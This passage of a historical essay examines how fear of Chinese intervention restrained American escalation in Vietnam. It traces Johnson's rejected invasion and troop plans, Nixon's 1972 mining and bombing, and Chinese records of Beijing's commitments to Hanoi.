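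A review completed in July made the idea even less attractive. It found that the North had tripled its troops above the demilitarized zone since 1965, to 41,000 men in three divisions, and had 452 anti-aircraft guns in the region.

### Westmoreland's requests and the Tet review

General Westmoreland asked for more troops every year, mainly to fight in the South. His larger requests would also have given him enough men for operations across the borders.

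| Request | Troops | Main idea outside South Vietnam | Johnson's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1966 | About 540,000 in the country by the end of 1967 | None that depended on invading the North | A ceiling of about 470,000 |
| Spring 1967 | 80,000 more as a minimum, or 200,000 more for about 670,000 in all | A drive into Laos, led by South Vietnamese troops | A ceiling of about 525,000 |
| February 1968 | 206,000 more, for about 730,000 in all | Attacks in Laos and Cambodia and a landing just north of the demilitarized zone | A ceiling of 549,500 |

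In late April 1967 Westmoreland defended the second request at the White House. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, preferred invading the southern part of North Vietnam to entering Laos, and said that if the country was going to mobilize, it should use the troops for something spectacular. Westmoreland answered that the weather ruled out a landing before 1968. According to the Pentagon Papers, Wheeler mentioned that the chiefs might want to send ground troops into the North. Johnson asked at what point Hanoi would call for Chinese volunteers, and Westmoreland replied only, "That is a good question."

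McNamara replied in a memorandum on May 19. He argued that the outcome depended on what happened inside South Vietnam, and saw no reason to think operations in Laos or the North would change the balance there. He also warned that adding 200,000 men would set off demands for more drastic action, possibly including ground operations in the North. In July, according to the State Department's *Notes of Meeting* (1967), Johnson, Westmoreland, McNamara and Wheeler agreed on a smaller increase.

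Plans for a landing returned early in 1968, when North Vietnamese troops surrounded the Marine base at Khe Sanh, just south of the demilitarized zone. According to *'Fracture Jaw'*, the Marine Corps began planning an amphibious invasion, while the Army separately planned to use tactical nuclear weapons if the base was about to fall. President Johnson stopped the nuclear planning in February. Tom Johnson, an aide who took notes for him, later recalled that the president feared a wider war in which China would intervene, as it had in Korea.

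After the Tet Offensive, Wheeler and Westmoreland asked for 206,000 more men. The first troops would have reinforced the South. The later ones would have rebuilt the depleted reserve in the United States or, if Johnson approved a more aggressive strategy, given Westmoreland enough men for his attacks across the borders. Clifford, who became secretary of defense on March 1, led a review of the request. He asked how long the war would take with the extra men and whether the military would need still more, and nobody could give him a firm answer.

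Those reviewing the request had enough reason to reject it even without the risk of Chinese intervention. Granting it would have required a large reserve call-up and much more money, in an election year, for a strategy that civilian officials no longer trusted. But the risk still mattered in deciding whether to invade North Vietnam, the one option that William Bundy's paper of February 29 had singled out as too likely to provoke China or the Soviet Union.

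### How often anyone proposed an invasion

According to the available record, the Joint Chiefs never formally recommended between 1965 and 1968 that Johnson invade North Vietnam to take Hanoi or overthrow the government. Ky and other South Vietnamese leaders called for a march north, but Lodge told the July 1965 meeting that their campaign was only propaganda. Rostow argued for a limited invasion, while Mule Shoe was never recommended to the president. Westmoreland's proposed 1968 landing was one possible use for the extra troops he requested, not the main reason he requested them.

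In October 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave President Johnson a list of policies that they believed were slowing progress in the war. The list, in a memorandum reproduced in the Pentagon Papers, included avoiding a wider war with China or the Soviet Union, having no present intention of invading the North, and not seeking to overthrow its government. The chiefs recommended heavier bombing, mining the ports, and operations in Laos and Cambodia, but not an invasion of the North.

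The VVA Veteran describes two opposing criticisms of the Joint Chiefs. The retired general H. R. McMaster has criticized them for not offering Johnson extreme options such as an invasion, while the late Colonel Herbert Schandler criticized them for constantly proposing large escalations. Both are partly right, since the chiefs kept asking for more bombing and more troops but avoided proposing an invasion, the one escalation they expected Johnson to refuse for fear of Chinese intervention.

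The chiefs' silence about an invasion is weak evidence of what they thought it could achieve, since an adviser may leave out an option because he thinks it foolish or because he knows the president will reject it. Wheeler's decision on Mule Shoe suggests the second reason, but General Johnson's opposition suggests that at least one chief had his own doubts.

### A North safe from invasion

The less Hanoi feared an invasion, the fewer troops it had to keep at home and the more of its regular army it could send south. American intelligence estimated that about 36,000 men came from the North in 1965 and about 90,000 in 1966.

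China made it easier for North Vietnam to send soldiers south. In June 1965 it promised to act as Hanoi's strategic reserve if American ground troops invaded, a role that North Vietnamese divisions would otherwise have had to fill. Walton argues that China's anti-aircraft and railway troops, who numbered 170,000 at their peak, also freed Northern soldiers who would have had to stay to do the same work.

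Hanoi kept troops to defend the North. Some of the 41,000 men near the demilitarized zone in 1967 were probably there to meet a landing, but divisions in that area also attacked the Marines on the other side, so the men can't be neatly divided between the two purposes. Hanoi took far greater risks after the American ground war ended. For its final offensive in 1975, it sent almost every regular infantry division south and kept only about one at home.

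Washington might have kept more of the Northern army in the North by threatening a landing it did not intend to make. Far fewer people would have died with Marines waiting off the coast than in Mule Shoe. But a threat that convinced Hanoi a landing was coming might also have convinced Beijing. The assurances that Washington gave China in 1965 reduced the risk of a wider war, but they also gave Hanoi reason to think it could send more troops south.

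Walton overstates the effect of American caution about China when he treats it as a major cause of defeat. Many of the insurgents were southerners, and South Vietnam's governments were weak for reasons that had little to do with where Hanoi kept its divisions. The caution hurt the American war effort most in the fighting between regular armies near the demilitarized zone and in the highlands, where fewer Northern troops would have made an immediate difference.

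### Would a ground move have won the war?

Harry Summers, an Army colonel, made the best-known case for blocking the North Vietnamese army with a defensive line across Laos in *On Strategy* (1982). He thought the United States had exhausted itself chasing guerrillas, when the decisive threat was the regular army that eventually took Saigon with tanks. He argued that about eight American, South Korean and South Vietnamese divisions should have held a line along the demilitarized zone and across Laos to the Mekong River, while the rest of the South Vietnamese army fought the guerrillas behind it. Summers took this idea from General Bruce Palmer, a former deputy to William Westmoreland. Palmer's plan also included threatening a landing near the port of Vinh to keep Northern troops at home.

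Summers proposed a military line that ran mostly through Laos, although he is often cited for the view that the United States should have invaded North Vietnam. Bui Tin, a North Vietnamese colonel who later broke with the party, supported the Laos part of his argument. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 1995 that Hanoi could not have won if Johnson had let Westmoreland cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail there. His testimony is useful, but it is one officer's view after 20 years, and it is not evidence about whether an invasion of the North would have worked.

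The line would have been hard to hold. It would have stretched some 200 miles through forest and mountains, and the troops in Laos would have depended largely on one poor road. Hanoi could have chosen where to attack, and the insurgents needed so few outside supplies that enough could have leaked through. Blocking the trail would probably have hurt Hanoi more than bombing the trail did, because ground troops could also have stopped men on foot. But the United States would have had to keep those divisions in place for years, or until South Vietnam could replace them.

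Walton goes further than Summers and argues that invading the North offered the best chance of a quick and favorable settlement. To defend their cities, the communists would have had to mass their troops instead of using guerrilla tactics, and American aircraft and artillery could then have destroyed those troops. If the communists had retreated to the far north or into China, they would have given up most of their people and industry.

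This is a good argument that the Americans could have taken Hanoi, but it is much less convincing about what would have happened next. The French had retaken the city by early 1947 and stayed for more than seven years. Throughout the war they struggled to control the villages of the Red River Delta, even with tens of thousands of soldiers stationed there. Ho's government withdrew to the hills near the Chinese border, kept fighting, and eventually won.

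An American occupation of North Vietnam could easily have faced an insurgency. The North had roughly 18 million people. A later rule of thumb calls for about 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants to counter an insurgency, or some 360,000 men in the North alone. The rule is crude, and a defeated population might have submitted to a smaller force. But by the end of 1967 Johnson already had about half a million American troops in the South, and they had not secured it.

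South Vietnam could hardly have taken over the North for the Americans. At the July 1965 meetings, McNamara said its army had a high desertion rate and disputed reports that the rate was falling. Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, told Johnson he did not think "we ought to take this government seriously". South Vietnam became somewhat more stable after 1965, but it never controlled all of its countryside.

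The extra soldiers needed for an invasion would have had to come from the reserves or from forces assigned elsewhere. Poole describes the chiefs trying throughout these years to restore the pool of units in the United States that Vietnam was draining. Johnson could have called up the reserves, so the shortage was partly his choice. But a call-up would have meant asking Congress and the public to accept a much larger war.

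Summers thought that mobilizing the country openly would have strengthened support for the war. It might have in 1965, when most Americans approved of fighting. Ball had shown Johnson a chart of public support for the Korean War, which fell as casualties rose and then settled at around half the public. A quick victory in the North might have avoided a similar decline, but a costly occupation would probably have caused one.

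The smaller landings would have done only temporary damage. Mule Shoe's troops would have left after two weeks, and North Vietnam could then have rebuilt its depots. A raid could delay an offensive, but it was unlikely to make Hanoi abandon the war, and it was expected to result in more than 10,000 casualties.

### How much of the restraint was due to China

Fear of China most affected which operations anyone was willing to propose. It ruled out Wheeler's idea of holding territory in the North before his staff had studied the idea. It also explains why Wheeler thought he needed a unanimous recommendation even for a two-week raid, and why Bundy in 1968 still treated an invasion as different from every other escalation he considered.

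Other problems did more than fear of China to stop the limited landings. In 1967 these included the lack of ships and troops, General Johnson's opposition and the forecast casualties. In 1968 they were the size of the troop request, its cost and the loss of confidence after Tet. Concern that the Soviet Union might feel obliged to defend an ally added to the case against a full invasion.

Fear of China also contributed to some of these obstacles. The chiefs kept forces in the Pacific in case China attacked, and Johnson cited China's possible reaction as one reason for not going on a war footing in 1965. Without that fear, he might have had more troops available, though his domestic program also gave him a reason to avoid mobilizing.

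The Korean War gives a rough idea of what Washington might have done in Vietnam if it had not feared China. In the autumn of 1950, when most officials thought Chinese intervention unlikely, Truman sent an army into North Korea to unify the country. But North Korea's army had just collapsed, unlike North Vietnam's. Without the Chinese threat, Johnson might well have allowed a landing in the southern part of North Vietnam, or at least kept threatening one. A march on Hanoi seems less likely, because he would still have needed several hundred thousand more soldiers and a government able to hold the North after they left.

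## Bombing and mining in 1972, after the opening to China

In 1972 President Richard Nixon mined Haiphong and sent B-52s over Hanoi, neither of which Johnson had been willing to do. The danger of war with China had fallen a long way by then, but other things had changed too, and some of them would have favored heavier bombing even if China had been as threatening as before. Nixon's escalation therefore does not by itself show that China had been the main restraint on Johnson.

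### Why China had become less dangerous

The main reason was China's quarrel with the Soviet Union. In June 1965 Zhou Enlai still described helping Vietnam as a way to break an American encirclement of China. Khoo (2010) argues in *Breaking the Ring of Encirclement* that Moscow began to replace Washington as Beijing's chief adversary within about a year, after the Soviets signed a treaty with Mongolia and stationed troops on the Chinese border. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese soldiers fought on that border. According to *The Vietnam War and the Sino-Soviet Split* (2024), a chapter in the Cambridge history of the war, a Soviet invasion then seemed possible at any moment. China could hardly want to fight the Americans in the south as well.

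The last Chinese anti-aircraft units left North Vietnam in March 1969, and the last support troops left in July 1970. American bombers in 1972 therefore no longer risked killing Chinese soldiers, and American troops advancing on Hanoi would not have encountered them.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, secretly visited Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon went in February 1972. China had not consulted Hanoi. In November 1971 the North Vietnamese premier, Pham Van Dong, went to Beijing to ask the Chinese to withdraw Nixon's invitation, but they refused.

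Beijing now stood to gain from an American exit from Vietnam. In the communiqué that ended Nixon's visit, the United States promised to reduce its forces on Taiwan as tension in the area diminished. William Rogers, the secretary of state, told Taiwan's ambassador that the phrase about tension referred to the withdrawal from Vietnam, according to official documents in *China, March–December 1972*. About 6,000 of the 8,200 American servicemen on the island were there to support the war in Indochina.

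China was still able to fight, but it now seemed less likely to want to. In the Nautilus Institute's *1972 CINCPAC China Assessment*, the American command in the Pacific estimated that China had enough forces opposite Southeast Asia to enter combat with little build-up or warning.

### The decision to mine Haiphong

On March 30, 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. Nixon answered with air strikes on the North. The Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018) recounts that American bombers accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships in April. Nixon was due in Moscow in late May for a summit on arms control.

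In a memorandum to Kissinger on April 30, printed in the official collection *Summit in the Balance*, Nixon said he wanted a three-day attack on Hanoi and Haiphong with at least 100 B-52s. He argued that he had to strike within days because the Moscow summit would soon restrict him, as the China summit had done "during and after" his visit. The opening to China had therefore restrained him for a time because he had a new relationship to protect, not because he feared Chinese military intervention.

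Nixon put the mining plan to his advisers on the morning of May 8. The minutes of the meeting, in the National Security Archive's *National Security Council Meeting*, cover more than three hours of talk and don't record anyone raising the possibility that China would enter the war. The CIA director read out a separate assessment that may have touched on it. Johnson had repeatedly pressed his generals on China in July 1965, but Nixon asked about rail lines, fuel stocks and the summit, which Kissinger thought the Soviets were more likely than not to cancel.

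The advisers disagreed about whether mining would work. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, said that nearly all the military equipment already came by rail, that Hanoi had about four months' supply of fuel, and that South Vietnamese soldiers would decide the battle on the ground. Later in the meeting, Kissinger pointed out that North Vietnam imported 2.2 million tons by sea and only 300,000 tons by rail, so mining would force it to move the seaborne cargo onto railways that American aircraft would be attacking. Nixon admitted that the plan might fail, but he thought that taking no further action was more likely to fail.

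Nixon and Kissinger seem to have expected China to protest and hoped it would do no more. Kissinger later wrote that their public statements were meant to persuade "Moscow and Peking to acquiesce in our course", a passage quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. On the evening of May 8, shortly before Nixon announced the mining on television, Kissinger's aide Peter Rodman took a letter from Nixon to Huang Hua, China's ambassador to the United Nations. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, New York, May 8, 1972, 8:45-9:10 p.m.*, Huang read it slowly and somberly and promised to send it on to Zhou. He also offered Rodman more tea, and they chatted about the pandas that China had given the United States.

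Nixon said in the speech that the mining was not directed against any other country, and he addressed part of it to the Soviet Union, whose ships used Haiphong. The Navy called the mining Operation Pocket Money. Nine aircraft laid the first 36 mines, which stayed inactive for three days so foreign ships could leave, according to Navy Times' *Inside America's daring plan to mine Haiphong Harbor* (2020).

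### China's response

Beijing complained on May 9 that American forces had damaged two Chinese freighters, according to The VVA Veteran. Two days later it issued a formal statement, which its UN mission circulated as *Letter Dated 12 May 1972 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The government condemned the mining and called China a "powerful backing" and a "reliable rear area" for the Vietnamese. It named no military step and no condition for taking one. Its officials had singled out a ground invasion in 1965, but it now promised to "support and assist" the Vietnamese whether the Americans fought on land, at sea or in the air.

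On May 15 Kissinger told a crisis committee that the Chinese had been "amazingly quiet so far", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Washington Special Actions Group Meeting*. China was still giving Hanoi some help. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought 30 or 40 North Vietnamese aircraft were sheltering at Chinese bases, from which they could return to the fighting. Nobody at the meeting proposed attacking them there.

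In June American aircraft strayed over the border several times. China protested that they had penetrated ten kilometers into its airspace on June 9, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, New York, June 10, 1972, 4-4:45 p.m.*, and had dropped bombs on its territory on June 10. China had shot down two American aircraft that crossed the border in August 1967, but this time it complained through its UN mission. Washington apologized for the accidental bombing and promised new procedures to keep its aircraft away. A week later Kissinger arrived in Beijing to what he called his "warmest" reception yet, according to summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*. Zhou told him that the war would not interfere with better relations.

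### The two Linebacker campaigns

Linebacker, the bombing campaign that accompanied the mining, ran from May 10 to October 23, 1972, when Nixon stopped attacks north of the 20th parallel because the peace talks in Paris were close to an agreement. The main task of the Air Force and Navy pilots was to cut the railways from China and the roads south. Moorer reported that within a week they had cut the northeast and northwest rail lines out of Hanoi and brought down almost every bridge between Hanoi and Haiphong, while losing four planes to enemy fighters. By the usual count, they dropped about 155,000 tons of bombs during Linebacker, roughly a quarter of the tonnage dropped during more than three and a half years of Rolling Thunder, and lost more than 100 aircraft.

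The October agreement collapsed when South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, rejected it and North Vietnam reopened some points. Nixon then re-mined Haiphong and ordered Linebacker II, the "Christmas bombing" of December 18 to 29. B-52s flew more than 700 sorties, mostly against railway yards, depots and power plants around Hanoi and Haiphong. The B-52s and smaller aircraft together dropped about 20,000 tons of bombs. North Vietnamese missiles shot down 15 B-52s, and North Vietnam reported more than 1,600 civilians killed in the two cities.

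China again objected to the campaign but took no military action. That winter Zhou wrote to Nixon that Kissinger would be welcome in Beijing after a Vietnam settlement, rather than at the time they had planned (*Letter From Chinese Premier Zhou Enlai to President Nixon*).

| Limit | 1965–1968 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining the ports | Refused throughout | Ordered in May, repeated in December |
| B-52s over Hanoi and Haiphong | Not used | Used over Haiphong in April and over both cities in December |
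| Railways from China | Mostly closed to bombers at first, then opened piece by piece | A main target from the first week |
| Strip along the Chinese border | 25 to 30 nautical miles wide | Still restricted, with new precautions after the June incidents |
| Ground invasion of the North | None | None |

Nixon's bombing differed from Johnson's more in the targets he allowed and how quickly he allowed them than in the number of aircraft. When he asked on May 8 whether he would have more planes than in 1968, Moorer answered that he would have fewer. Nixon told his advisers that the risk made no sense without an all-out effort against the railways, and that there could be no "stop-start bombing".

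### Was China the main thing that had changed?

In 1972 Nixon took several steps that officials had earlier rejected partly for fear of China, and his advisers barely discussed the risk of Chinese intervention. This is the best evidence that the fear had limited earlier escalation. With that risk now much lower, the same bombing was much easier to justify.

The timing is weaker evidence that fear of China had limited American escalation. The danger from China fell in stages from the late 1960s. The last Chinese troops had left North Vietnam by the summer of 1970, and Kissinger first visited China a year later, but Nixon began heavy, sustained bombing of the North only after Hanoi's offensive in the spring of 1972. The opening to China may have made it safer for him to escalate, but he did so in response to the offensive. Even in February 1968, William Bundy had not expected all-out bombing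 or mining to bring China into the war, yet Johnson still held back.

Hanoi's offensive also made bombing more useful. The guerrillas of 1965 had needed about 12 tons of supplies a day from outside, while the army of 1972 needed fuel and shells for tanks and heavy guns. "The consumption rates are much higher," Moorer told Nixon. He added that the railways would make better targets, because Hanoi had used only 10 to 15 percent of their capacity between 1965 and 1968 and would now have to fill them with trains. Pape and Clodfelter think air power can work in this kind of war. Hanoi's offensive did stall that summer, though South Vietnamese troops and American air support in the South contributed a great deal to that.

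The rule of gain and loss shows why this makes the comparison hard to interpret. With the invented numbers used earlier, a president who sees a 10% chance of Chinese entry does not escalate, because the expected loss of 20 exceeds the gain of 10. He escalates if the chance falls to 2%, or if it stays at 10% and the gain rises to 30. Between 1968 and 1972 the gain rose and the chance of Chinese entry fell, and either change alone could have been enough to explain the escalation.

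American troops were also leaving. Only 69,000 remained in South Vietnam by May 1972, down from about half a million in 1968, so air power was the main tool Nixon had left. The withdrawal probably also reduced the risk of Chinese intervention. In 1965 INR had warned that sudden heavy bombing might look to Beijing like preparation for an invasion. Beijing had much less reason to fear an invasion in 1972, when American troops were withdrawing.

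Laser-guided bombs let a few aircraft destroy bridges that hundreds of sorties had failed to bring down in the 1960s, including the railway bridge at Thanh Hoa. They also made it easier to strike near cities while killing fewer civilians. Concern about civilian deaths had been one reason for sparing Hanoi and Haiphong. But guided bombs don't explain the mining or the December B-52 raids, which used unguided bombs.

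As in 1967, the main foreign risk of mining was the Soviet reaction. But in 1972 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wanted an arms agreement and better relations with Washington, and INR judged his government's protest mild. The summit went ahead, and on May 26 he and Nixon signed the first treaty limiting strategic arms. On May 8, however, Nixon had told his advisers to assume that there would be no summit, and he ordered the mining that afternoon anyway. Some of the difference between 1968 and 1972 therefore came from the change of president, since Nixon was willing to lose a summit he badly wanted.

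So much changed at once that the comparison cannot show how much of Johnson's caution about bombing came from fear of China. By 1972 the United States could mine the ports and bomb Hanoi heavily without China entering the war, but this is weak evidence of what China would have done in 1965, when it had no understanding with Washington and was sending its own troops into North Vietnam.

The events of 1972 are even less useful for judging how China would have responded to an invasion. Moorer told Nixon that only an amphibious landing would be more effective than mining and bombing. Nixon had a Marine division on Okinawa, but he answered that he had promised not to send in ground troops. He still wanted to leave the threat of a landing "hanging over them." Because he had ruled out a landing for domestic reasons, China's reaction to American troops in the North, the danger that had worried Johnson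 most, remained untested.

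## Whether China would have fought

Historians now have a partial record of what Chinese leaders privately promised North Vietnam they would do if the Americans invaded. It suggests that China would probably have fought to stop an advance on Hanoi in 1965. A short landing in the far south of North Vietnam would have been much less likely to bring in the Chinese army. By 1967 China was in such turmoil that it is hard to say how it would have responded even to an advance on Hanoi.

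### The Chinese and Vietnamese sources

For about twenty years the debate relied mainly on American intelligence and China's public statements. From the late 1980s Chinese publishers released military histories, memoirs, chronologies of diplomatic meetings and selections from leaders' papers. The historians Chen Jian and Qiang Zhai used these sources to write some of the first detailed accounts in English. Zhai's *Beijing and the Vietnam Conflict, 1964-1965* (2014), first published in the *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* No. 6/7 (Winter 1995), sets out most of what China offered Hanoi.

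The Chinese books quote from archives that are mostly closed to outsiders, so readers see only what the editors chose to print. One of the most useful, a history of the army during the Cultural Revolution, was withdrawn from circulation soon after it appeared, amid allegations that it disclosed secrets, which is some reason to trust it. *77 Conversations Between Chinese and Foreign Leaders on the Wars in Indochina* (Westad, Chen and colleagues, 1998) collects records of the talks themselves. Westad writes in the introduction that these records give some of the first true glimpses inside the alliance but are not enough to rewrite its history.

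Vietnam has released much less. In *China Contributed Substantially to Vietnam War Victory, Claims Scholar*, Zhai told DiIorio that Hanoi had been slow to open its archives and that Vietnamese scholars rarely cited archival evidence. A major Vietnamese source on the quarrel between the allies is a White Paper the government issued in 1979, the year the two countries fought a border war. Hanoi then wanted to show that China had let it down, while Beijing wanted to show that it had been generous. Historians can seldom check one side's account of a promise against the other side's files.

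Even after making a well-documented promise, China's leaders could still have decided not to go to war over Vietnam. They had changed their minds about Korea in October 1950, going from reluctance to favoring intervention within about two weeks.

### What China promised Hanoi

In the 1950s China mostly urged Hanoi to be patient, as Chinese leaders did not want another war like Korea. When the North Vietnamese asked in 1958 for comments on their plans for the South, the Chinese leaders told them to build socialism in the North and do "long-term underground work" in the South.

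Mao took a harder line in 1962. That February Wang Jiaxiang, who ran the Chinese party's foreign liaison department, warned his colleagues against being drawn into a "Korea-style war" in Vietnam and proposed cutting foreign aid to what China could afford. Mao condemned the proposal. That summer Ho Chi Minh went to Beijing to discuss a possible American attack, and China gave him 90,000 rifles and other guns, enough for 230 battalions.

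According to one Chinese source that Zhai cites, China and North Vietnam agreed in 1963 that China would send combat troops if American soldiers crossed the 17th parallel. The Chinese would fight in the North, freeing North Vietnamese troops to march south. Zhai warns that the date and details of this agreement are unclear.

In June 1964 Mao told the North Vietnamese chief of staff, Van Tien Dung, that their two countries had to deal with the enemy together "without conditions". After the first American air strikes that August, China moved four air divisions and an anti-aircraft division close to Vietnam and sent a team into the country to prepare for a possible deployment of support troops. But Mao also advised the North Vietnamese on how to fight without a Chinese army. In October, according to *The Vietnam War and the Sino-Soviet Split*, he told them that if the Americans were determined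 to invade, North Vietnam could let them come inland but should keep its main force out of a head-on battle, saying, "So long as the green mountain is there, how can you ever lack firewood?" He expected an invasion to trap the Americans in a long guerrilla war.

The bombing led Hanoi to ask China for more help. On April 8, 1965, Le Duan told Liu Shaoqi in Beijing that he wanted volunteer pilots, volunteer soldiers and engineers. Liu promised to send whatever China could but added, according to Digital History's *Liu Shaoqi and Le Duan*, "If you do not invite us, we will not come." This left the first move to Hanoi and meant China had no duty to act until Hanoi asked.

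In early June, Dung and Luo Ruiqing, the Chinese chief of staff, agreed on terms for different levels of American action. They also discussed how Chinese ground troops would fight. The Chinese could strengthen the North Vietnamese defenses while Hanoi prepared a counteroffensive, or they could attack on their own to seize the initiative.

Erik Villard, a historian at the U.S. Army Center of Military History, gives a somewhat different version on HistoryNet, based on work that Chinese scholars first published in the mid-1990s. Unlike Zhai's account of the June terms, it distinguishes between the lower and upper parts of North Vietnam.

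| American action | June 1965 terms, according to Zhai | Chinese position, according to HistoryNet |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing the North while fighting on the ground in the South | Hanoi fights by itself, with whatever support it needs | More aid, and support troops kept away from the demilitarized zone |
| Air and naval support for a South Vietnamese invasion | Chinese air and naval support | Not covered |
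| Invasion of the lower part of the North only | Chinese army as a strategic reserve, fighting "whenever necessary" | As much aid as Hanoi needs to repel it with its own troops |
| Invasion of the upper part of the North | The same | Chinese combat units |
| Bombing of southern China | Not covered | Chinese combat units sent into North Vietnam |

The two versions are compatible if "whenever necessary" meant that the Chinese reserve would stay back as long as North Vietnam was coping. China might then have responded to a landing near the 17th parallel with only weapons and advice, while an advance on Hanoi would have required the reserve. But the phrase also let Chinese leaders decide what was necessary, and they could have found reasons to move early or not at all.

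### Ground troops but no pilots

China sent more than 320,000 support troops to North Vietnam. About 150,000 served in anti-aircraft units, and most of the rest were engineers. About 1,100 died and more than 4,000 were wounded.

China never sent the pilots Le Duan had wanted to keep American bombers south of the 20th or 19th parallel, protect Hanoi and the main transport routes, and raise morale. In June Luo and Dung had agreed that Chinese volunteers could fly Vietnamese aircraft, Chinese pilots could bring their own aircraft to Vietnamese airfields, or Chinese fighters could operate from China and land in Vietnam only to refuel. But the 1979 White Paper states that on July 16, 1965, the Chinese general staff told Hanoi that "the time was not appropriate".

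Zhai suggests that China had second thoughts about sending pilots because its air force was weak, and perhaps because it wanted to avoid a direct clash with the United States. The second reason probably mattered more. In September 1966 North Korea, a much smaller country, agreed to supply pilots for two companies of MiG-17s and one of MiG-21s, with Vietnam providing the aircraft, according to the Wilson Center's *General Vo Nguyen Giap's Decision On North Korea's Request*. China could surely have sent as many. But it would have run a greater risk, because the Americans could have responded by bombing the Chinese bases just across the border, whereas North Korea's airfields were far from the war.

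Meanwhile, China was becoming more willing to fight American aircraft over its own territory. In January 1965, its military leaders ordered their forces not to attack American aircraft that entered Chinese airspace. Mao lifted the order on April 9, after American aircraft flew over Hainan, a large Chinese island east of North Vietnam. On September 20, a Chinese fighter shot down an American F-104 over Hainan, according to The National Interest's *America's Last 'Pivot' to Asia* (2015).

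China's refusal to send pilots is the best evidence for the view that it would have stayed out. Within about six weeks of agreeing on ways to provide them, China backed away from a commitment that risked direct combat with the Americans. But the bombing of 1965 threatened neither the survival of the North Vietnamese government nor the security of the Chinese border. An American army in Hanoi would have threatened both, so the refusal is weaker evidence of how China would have responded to an invasion than of how it would respond to the air war.

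### The case that China was bluffing or too weak

Summers complained that the United States had let itself "be bluffed by China throughout most of the war". He wrote that whether China ever intended to intervene was "a matter of conjecture". His main evidence was that Mao rejected a Soviet proposal in 1965 for joint action in Vietnam. Mao suspected Moscow of trying to draw him into a war with the United States. Summers took this to mean that Mao feared the Soviets more than the Americans and was not serious about fighting for Hanoi.

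Most of the Chinese evidence came out after Summers wrote in 1982, and some of it supports him. According to Westad and colleagues, China's leaders in 1965 and 1966 wanted to postpone any confrontation with the Americans until they had finished remaking their own party, and they worried that Soviet weapons for Hanoi might pull China into one. In September 1965 the Chinese press published a long article under the name of Lin Biao, the defense minister, which praised protracted war. The Johnson administration read it as a warning not to invade North Vietnam, while Hanoi, which had just been refused the pilots, read it as advice to be more cautious in the South.

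If China's threat kept Johnson from invading North Vietnam, it deterred him, whether or not Mao would have carried it out. Those who call the threat a bluff accept that it worked and are arguing that Johnson misjudged the risk, which he had to assess without these Chinese records.

In *Triumph Forsaken*, Moyar also argues that Washington exaggerated the danger from China. His book ends on July 28, 1965, so his argument cannot depend on the Cultural Revolution, which began the following year.

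Walton makes the most detailed case, arguing that China would probably have stayed out unless it felt threatened itself, and that it could not have changed the outcome much if it had intervened.

Walton's case that China would have stayed out starts with the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at rapid industrialization in the late 1950s. It caused a famine that he estimates killed 30 to 60 million people, though the top of that range is above most estimates. Hunger and discontent also spread through the army. The Soviet Union cut off its aid in 1960, which hurt Chinese industry and left the army short of modern equipment. Lin Biao, who had replaced a more professional defense minister in 1959, put political training ahead of military skill. China's easy victory over India in 1962 seemed to vindicate this approach, although a short war with a weak opponent was a poor test.

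Besides China's quarrel with the Soviet Union, Walton stresses the Cultural Revolution, which he thinks probably made any substantial Chinese military action in Vietnam unfeasible from late 1966. Leaders trying to save their careers had little attention to spare for Hanoi. Factions of young Red Guards fought each other and the army, and in 1967 the government brought some provincial officials to Beijing to keep them safe.

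Walton relies on a March 1964 estimate by the Joint Chiefs for his claim that China would have mattered little. They calculated that in the dry season, from November to May, China could supply 13 infantry divisions, without heavy artillery or armor, for the first stage of an offensive in Southeast Asia. Nine North Vietnamese divisions could fight alongside them. The rains would greatly reduce the number of divisions. China could also commit about 400 jet fighters and 125 light bombers.

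Walton thinks the Americans would quickly have won control of the air. Chinese units would then have moved at walking pace along roads under attack, while the Americans used helicopters, which they had mostly lacked in Korea. To hold territory, the Chinese would have had to gather in large formations, which American aircraft and artillery could have destroyed. The Chinese would also have had little chance of surprising American commanders, who were now looking for them. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt told Walton that senior officers had thought China would stay out, and that "if we were wrong, and they came, we could whip them".

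These are good reasons to think that China could not have driven the Americans out of Vietnam, but its entry would still have been serious. In July 1965 McNamara estimated that it would take 300,000 men to stop 31 Chinese divisions. At the same ratio, stopping 13 would take about 125,000, more than the whole reinforcement Johnson approved that month, though the need for troops may not shrink in proportion. The Joint Chiefs' figure was also for an offensive into other countries, and the Chinese would have found it easier to supply an army defending Hanoi, close to their border. They kept as many as 170,000 support troops in North Vietnam during the American bombing, though engineers need far less ammunition than infantry in battle.

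Walton cites a poll from March 1966 in which 73% of Americans wanted to continue the war even if China sent a great many troops, and only 8% wanted to withdraw. If China had intervened, support for the war might have fallen as it did during the Korean War, when the Americans stopped the Chinese army within months but fought for two more years.

### Korea and the Third Front

These weaknesses might not have kept China out of Vietnam, since it had entered the Korean War when it was even weaker. It had no nuclear weapons then, and Mao could not know that Truman would not use his. By late 1965, China had tested two nuclear devices. Walton points out that Mao had more to fear in Korea. This makes intervention in Vietnam less likely than it was in Korea, but does not establish how much less likely.

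Mao's actions at home are better evidence of what he expected. In April 1964 the Chinese general staff reported that 14 large cities held about 60% of the country's civil machinery industry and 52% of its defense industry. Most of China's big cities were near the coast and exposed to bombing. Mao approved the report on August 12, a week after the first American air strikes on North Vietnam. He then ordered factories, universities and research institutes moved to the mountains of the southwest and west, a program called the Third Front. He said workers should tear up rails elsewhere if there were not enough for the new lines.

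The program was very expensive. Each province also had to build its own small arms industry, and the revised five-year plan set aside three billion yuan for these lesser projects. According to Zhai, that was less than 5% of the money for the main program, so the main program must have had over 60 billion. In April 1965 Mao also told his generals to prepare for American paratroopers deep inside China by digging caves in the mountains and building hills where there were none.

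Mao probably did think that war with the United States was possible. A government would hardly spend so much on moving industry just to impress an opponent, least of all to remote valleys. The threat also let him mobilize the population for the radical policies he wanted at home, but that motive alone would not explain the move, since rallies and propaganda were far cheaper.

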